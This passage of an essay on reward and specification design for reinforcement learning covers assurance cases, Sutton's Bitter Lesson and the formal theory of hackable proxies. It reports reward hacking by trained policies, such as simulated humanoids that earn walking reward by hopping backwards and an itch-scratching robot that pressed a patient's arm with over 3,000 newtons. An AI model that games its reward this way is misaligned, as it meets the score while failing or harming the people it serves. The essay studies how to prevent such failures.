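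They argue against relying on tests because tests cover only the conditions in which they were run. If an automated car drives a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The team also notes that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers had developed a deeper theory. Better materials and inspection presumably helped too, so the comparison illustrates the value of theory but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from it.

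Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the idea in practice, with £59 million. The programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets an autonomous agent act only within proven limits. The plan had three parts, each meant to address an objection. The first would build a language in which experts could specify what safe behaviour means in the real world. The second would train a controller that had proven bounds and outperformed uncertified controllers in simulation. The third would get an organisation to use such a system, for example to balance a power grid.

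According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has since dropped its original plan for the second part of the programme and cancelled a further call for projects on physical systems. An updated plan from May 2026 focuses on tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified software and models, and ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. ARIA says it changed direction because general AI models advanced faster than it had projected, so better tools for them now seem more useful than specialised systems.

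That is a reasonable decision, but it leaves the original question about trained controllers open. Software is also easier to prove things about, because a program's text defines much of its behaviour exactly, whereas people have to build models of power grids or supply chains from observation. One team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry to build its supply chain models.

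### What an assurance case needs

Engineers in regulated industries rarely have a complete proof. They instead write an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt an existing method for machine learning to trained controllers. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages, each with its own evidence:

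1. **Scope:** a description of the system and its surroundings, and the requirements that the trained part must meet.
2. **Requirements:** a translation of these into terms the training engineers can use.
3. **Data:** plans for training, internal testing and independent verification. The developers don't see the verification plan.
4. **Learning:** a log of design choices, including the reward, and the internal test results.
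5. **Verification:** the independent team's results.
6. **Deployment:** tests of the whole system, and a log of erroneous behaviour.

The reward is only one item in this evidence, and the verification team judges the policy by other measures. This addresses a weakness in several of the cases, where the training score kept rising after the behaviour had stopped improving.

The team's worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions. The verifiers ran general tests and others that started close to the obstacle. They also built a simplified model of the vehicle from 5,000 trials and checked the requirements on it mathematically:

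| Measure | Developers' tests | General verification | Starts near obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collided | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The independent team found that the vehicle failed only near the obstacle, a weakness that had been hidden when the random test results were averaged. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend going back to the third stage.

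However, the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table. With 1,000 tests, a success rate near 60% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so 60.2% doesn't show that the vehicle meets the requirement. With 250 tests near the obstacle, the margin is about six points, so 57.6% doesn't show that it fails there. The table also gives average numbers of steps, but the 20-step limit applies to every mission, and an average of 15.9 is compatible with many missions that exceed it.

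One of the published formulas requires the vehicle to end in state 2 in at least 60% of missions, but the paper defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal. A verifier given this formula would approve a vehicle that crashes in most missions. The reward formula also subtracts a negative cost, so taken literally it gives the vehicle 10 points for crashing. Both errors are almost certainly misprints, given how the vehicle behaved, and a reader can find them because the requirements are in writing.

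Such an audit depends on researchers publishing their full specifications. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and length of a time step. The reviewers had to ask the other nine teams for the missing details.

### Knowledge against computation

The best-known argument against building expert knowledge into AI is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods win because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, researchers find it satisfying to build in what they know, and it helps at first, but their progress later levels off and a method that uses far more computation for search or learning overtakes theirs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition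 and computer vision. In chess, a program that relied on massive search overtook methods that tried to capture human understanding of the game.

Sutton grants that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other". But he argues that in practice, researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and that built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use. In the driving experiments, a detailed reward did better with small training batches and a simpler one did better with large batches, which fits his argument.

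A natural reply is that his examples concern method guidance. The chess researchers disagreed about how a program should find good moves, but nobody needed more computation to learn what checkmate was. The standard textbook that Sutton wrote with Andrew Barto draws the same line. As Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, quote it, a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". (They add that the textbook breaks its own rule by adding an exploration bonus to one agent's reward.)

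Recent work on automatic reward design supports both Sutton and this reply. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes rewards and revises them after training. Its "two small bitter lessons" are that searching can produce better rewards than people write by hand and can also improve the design procedure itself. The researchers tested 30 design choices, including several of their own ideas, and only four clearly helped. They then tried 24 combinations of simple choices and arrived at a method that outperformed the one they had started from.

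But the search improved only what the score measured. On simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward for walking or crawling, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripted policies earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Both raters helped write the study, so their finer judgements need confirmation, but few people would accept hopping backwards as walking. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

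More computation would probably not have fixed these policies, because the reference reward had no term for a natural gait. Somebody has to specify such a gait or judge it. The force on the patient's arm is easier to specify, since a sensor can measure it and an expert can set a limit.

Dalrymple quotes Sutton in his plan and accepts much of the argument. He writes that people should design a language in which AI systems and domain experts can build the models together, rather than try to list every kind of thing in the world by hand. He also wants people to audit the results. Search would then supply much of the knowledge, but in a form that people can still read. ARIA's later change of course also fits Sutton's pattern, since progress in general models made the planned specialised systems less attractive.

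### Proxies that can never mislead

Another objection applies to simple and detailed rewards alike. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a written reward (the *proxy*) is certain never to prefer the worse of two policies. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂(π) its return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

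J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. To increase its proxy reward, the robot must clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which gains the owner at least 1 point, while skipping the kitchen loses at most 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for a clean attic (worth 1 to the owner) than for a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2).

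A proxy reward that lists every room can still rank outcomes wrongly. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy counts each as 1. The attic and bedroom together then score 2 and the kitchen alone scores 1, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two are worth 2.5. Experts therefore have to get the weights right as well as the items, and the cooling managers found penalties of this kind very hard to state.

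Even the unhackable proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 from the proxy on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 and is worth 1, so the proxy ranks the less valuable robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can vary their action probabilities freely, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem.

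Their other main theorem is more encouraging. It states that for any finite set of policies, there is a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this requires one more condition. With two policies of different value, for example, a second reward can only rank them in the same order, reverse the order or rank them equally, so the only unhackable alternatives are trivial. The corrected theorem excludes such cases.

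These results set a very strict standard, under which a proxy counts as hackable even if the only reversal is tiny or involves a policy that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot whose reward would undervalue solving climate change. This hardly matters, because the robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings, and training led to reward hacking in five.

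*Correlated Proxies* (2024) seeks a more practical definition of hacking. It aims to separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true goal, and it doesn't count every suboptimal policy as hacking. This is more useful to an operator, because the strict definition treats a reward that leaves the kitchen slightly dusty the same as one that leads the robot to flood it.

Another reply is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that infers which true goals would explain the written reward. In a new situation, such as terrain absent during design, the system plans cautiously because several goals remain possible. The drawback is that people can no longer read the system's working goal directly from the specification.

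### Errors in the modelled world

A proof of a property covers only that property. For example, a proof that the delivery robot reaches the door within sixty steps does not show that it still has the parcel. The proof also depends on the world model, which can be wrong even when the property is specified correctly.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory of hackable rewards to errors in world models. It calls two models of an environment exploitable if one policy beats another in the first model and loses to it in the second. If policies can vary their action probabilities freely, exploitability is unavoidable unless the models rank all policies identically or one of them makes every policy equally good. Limiting the choice to a finite set of policies does not generally make exploitability avoidable, although it does make reward hacking avoidable.

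The same paper gives a more useful result for small errors. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities after any action. (Formally, δ is the total variation distance.) The model and reality can never disagree about two policies by more than ε points each, provided that

1/(1 − γ) ≤ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The left side is roughly the number of steps that matter to the learner. With γ = 0.9, it is 10, and so is the highest possible return. To keep disagreements within 1 point, δ must be at most about 1.2%. With γ = 0.99, both figures rise to 100, and keeping disagreements within 10 points, the same share of the maximum, requires δ to be at most about 0.11%. Planning ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model about ten times as accurate. Few models of a building or a plasma are that accurate for every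 action in every state.

Developers can respond by making the model pessimistic. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, to allow for more than can really happen. For example, engineers might prove that the delivery robot avoids anyone who moves at up to 2 metres per second. The proof holds for anyone within that limit, even if the model is wrong about how people usually walk, but not for somebody on a faster scooter. Allowing for higher speeds would extend the guarantee but might make the robot stop so often that it delivers late.

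### Testing the step from expert to reward

Experiments can help show whether a specification captures what the expert wants. Booth and colleagues ran one with 30 people who had researched, used or studied reinforcement learning. The agent lived in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal was to be hungry as little of the time as possible, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. Each participant chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

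The goal was simple and the participants knew it exactly, but 53% of them submitted a reward whose best policy failed to achieve it in at least some layouts. When food and water were close together, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

The most common cause was that participants rated how good each situation was and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay by the water and keep drinking, even though the ranking looks sensible. The agent collects 0.3 at nearly every step there, while walking to the food risks thirst, which brings negative rewards. Almost all participants (97%) added intermediate rewards, though every available algorithm could have learned from a reward for the goal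 alone.

Trial and error also led people to choose rewards that suited particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues examined 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68%), a reward they had discarded did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, one participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 and the final choice scored 1,031. In separate tests of 5,196 rewards, changing only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking of the rewards. Success in one training run is therefore weak evidence that a reward expresses the goal.

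The study used one toy task and one-hour sessions, so the percentages won't carry over to professional projects. However, the people who made the mistakes were trained in reinforcement learning, and the task required no knowledge of another field. An engineer who must also interpret what a physician or plant manager says has a harder job.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a way to test a reward before training. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* compares an expert's ranking of example runs with the ranking that the reward gives them:

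σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs of examples that the reward and the expert rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the expert. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a driving reward gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so it scores higher than the parked car, but a sensible expert prefers the parked car. The expert and the reward agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, and there are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't change this result in a task that never ends, if the runs in each pair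 start from the same distribution of states.

The coefficient counts every pair equally. A reward that ranked two harmless ways of parking in the wrong order would also get 0.67, although accepting a 10% chance of a crash is a far worse error. Someone therefore still has to check which pairs are ranked wrongly.

In a study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the same hunger task. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so the study shows only that the coefficient helps when the expert is consistent and right. The results also don't include the time it takes to produce a real ranking.

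In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers supplied the expert's preferences, and 11 other practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Policies trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when participants had the coefficient and 20% when they did not. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five members, and the smaller group's figures are consistent with one person's reward working every time and the other four never working. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

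The team therefore also used an automatic method to train reward models to agree with the preferences. In Gran Turismo 7, these models captured different driving styles more distinctly than models trained with the usual method. Learning a reward this way saves work, but if the reward is a neural network, it loses the readability that made written specifications attractive.

### Where each argument holds

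The case for detailed specifications is strongest when a requirement is part of the goal, a program can detect every violation, and the check depends on few assumptions about the world. The navigation robot's ban on back-and-forth turns nearly meets these conditions, since the verifier needed only the network and the geometry of the robot's sensors. "Hold this plasma shape" is just as exact, but any proof about it would depend on a model of the plasma. Fair racing has no exact definition, so a program cannot detect every violation.

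Sutton's argument is strongest where people can measure success directly, the system can practice freely, and nobody minds how it succeeds. Hints about method then help only temporarily and may get in the way later. The cooling plants did not fully meet any of these conditions. The controller had to learn in occupied buildings, and its operators cared about water temperatures as well as energy, so hand-written limits and switching rules made sense even if some of them increased energy use.

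The danger that Skalse and colleagues describe depends on how strongly training optimizes for the specification. A flawed specification can be good enough for choosing among finished answers but still be a poor target for reinforcement learning, as the medical rubrics showed.
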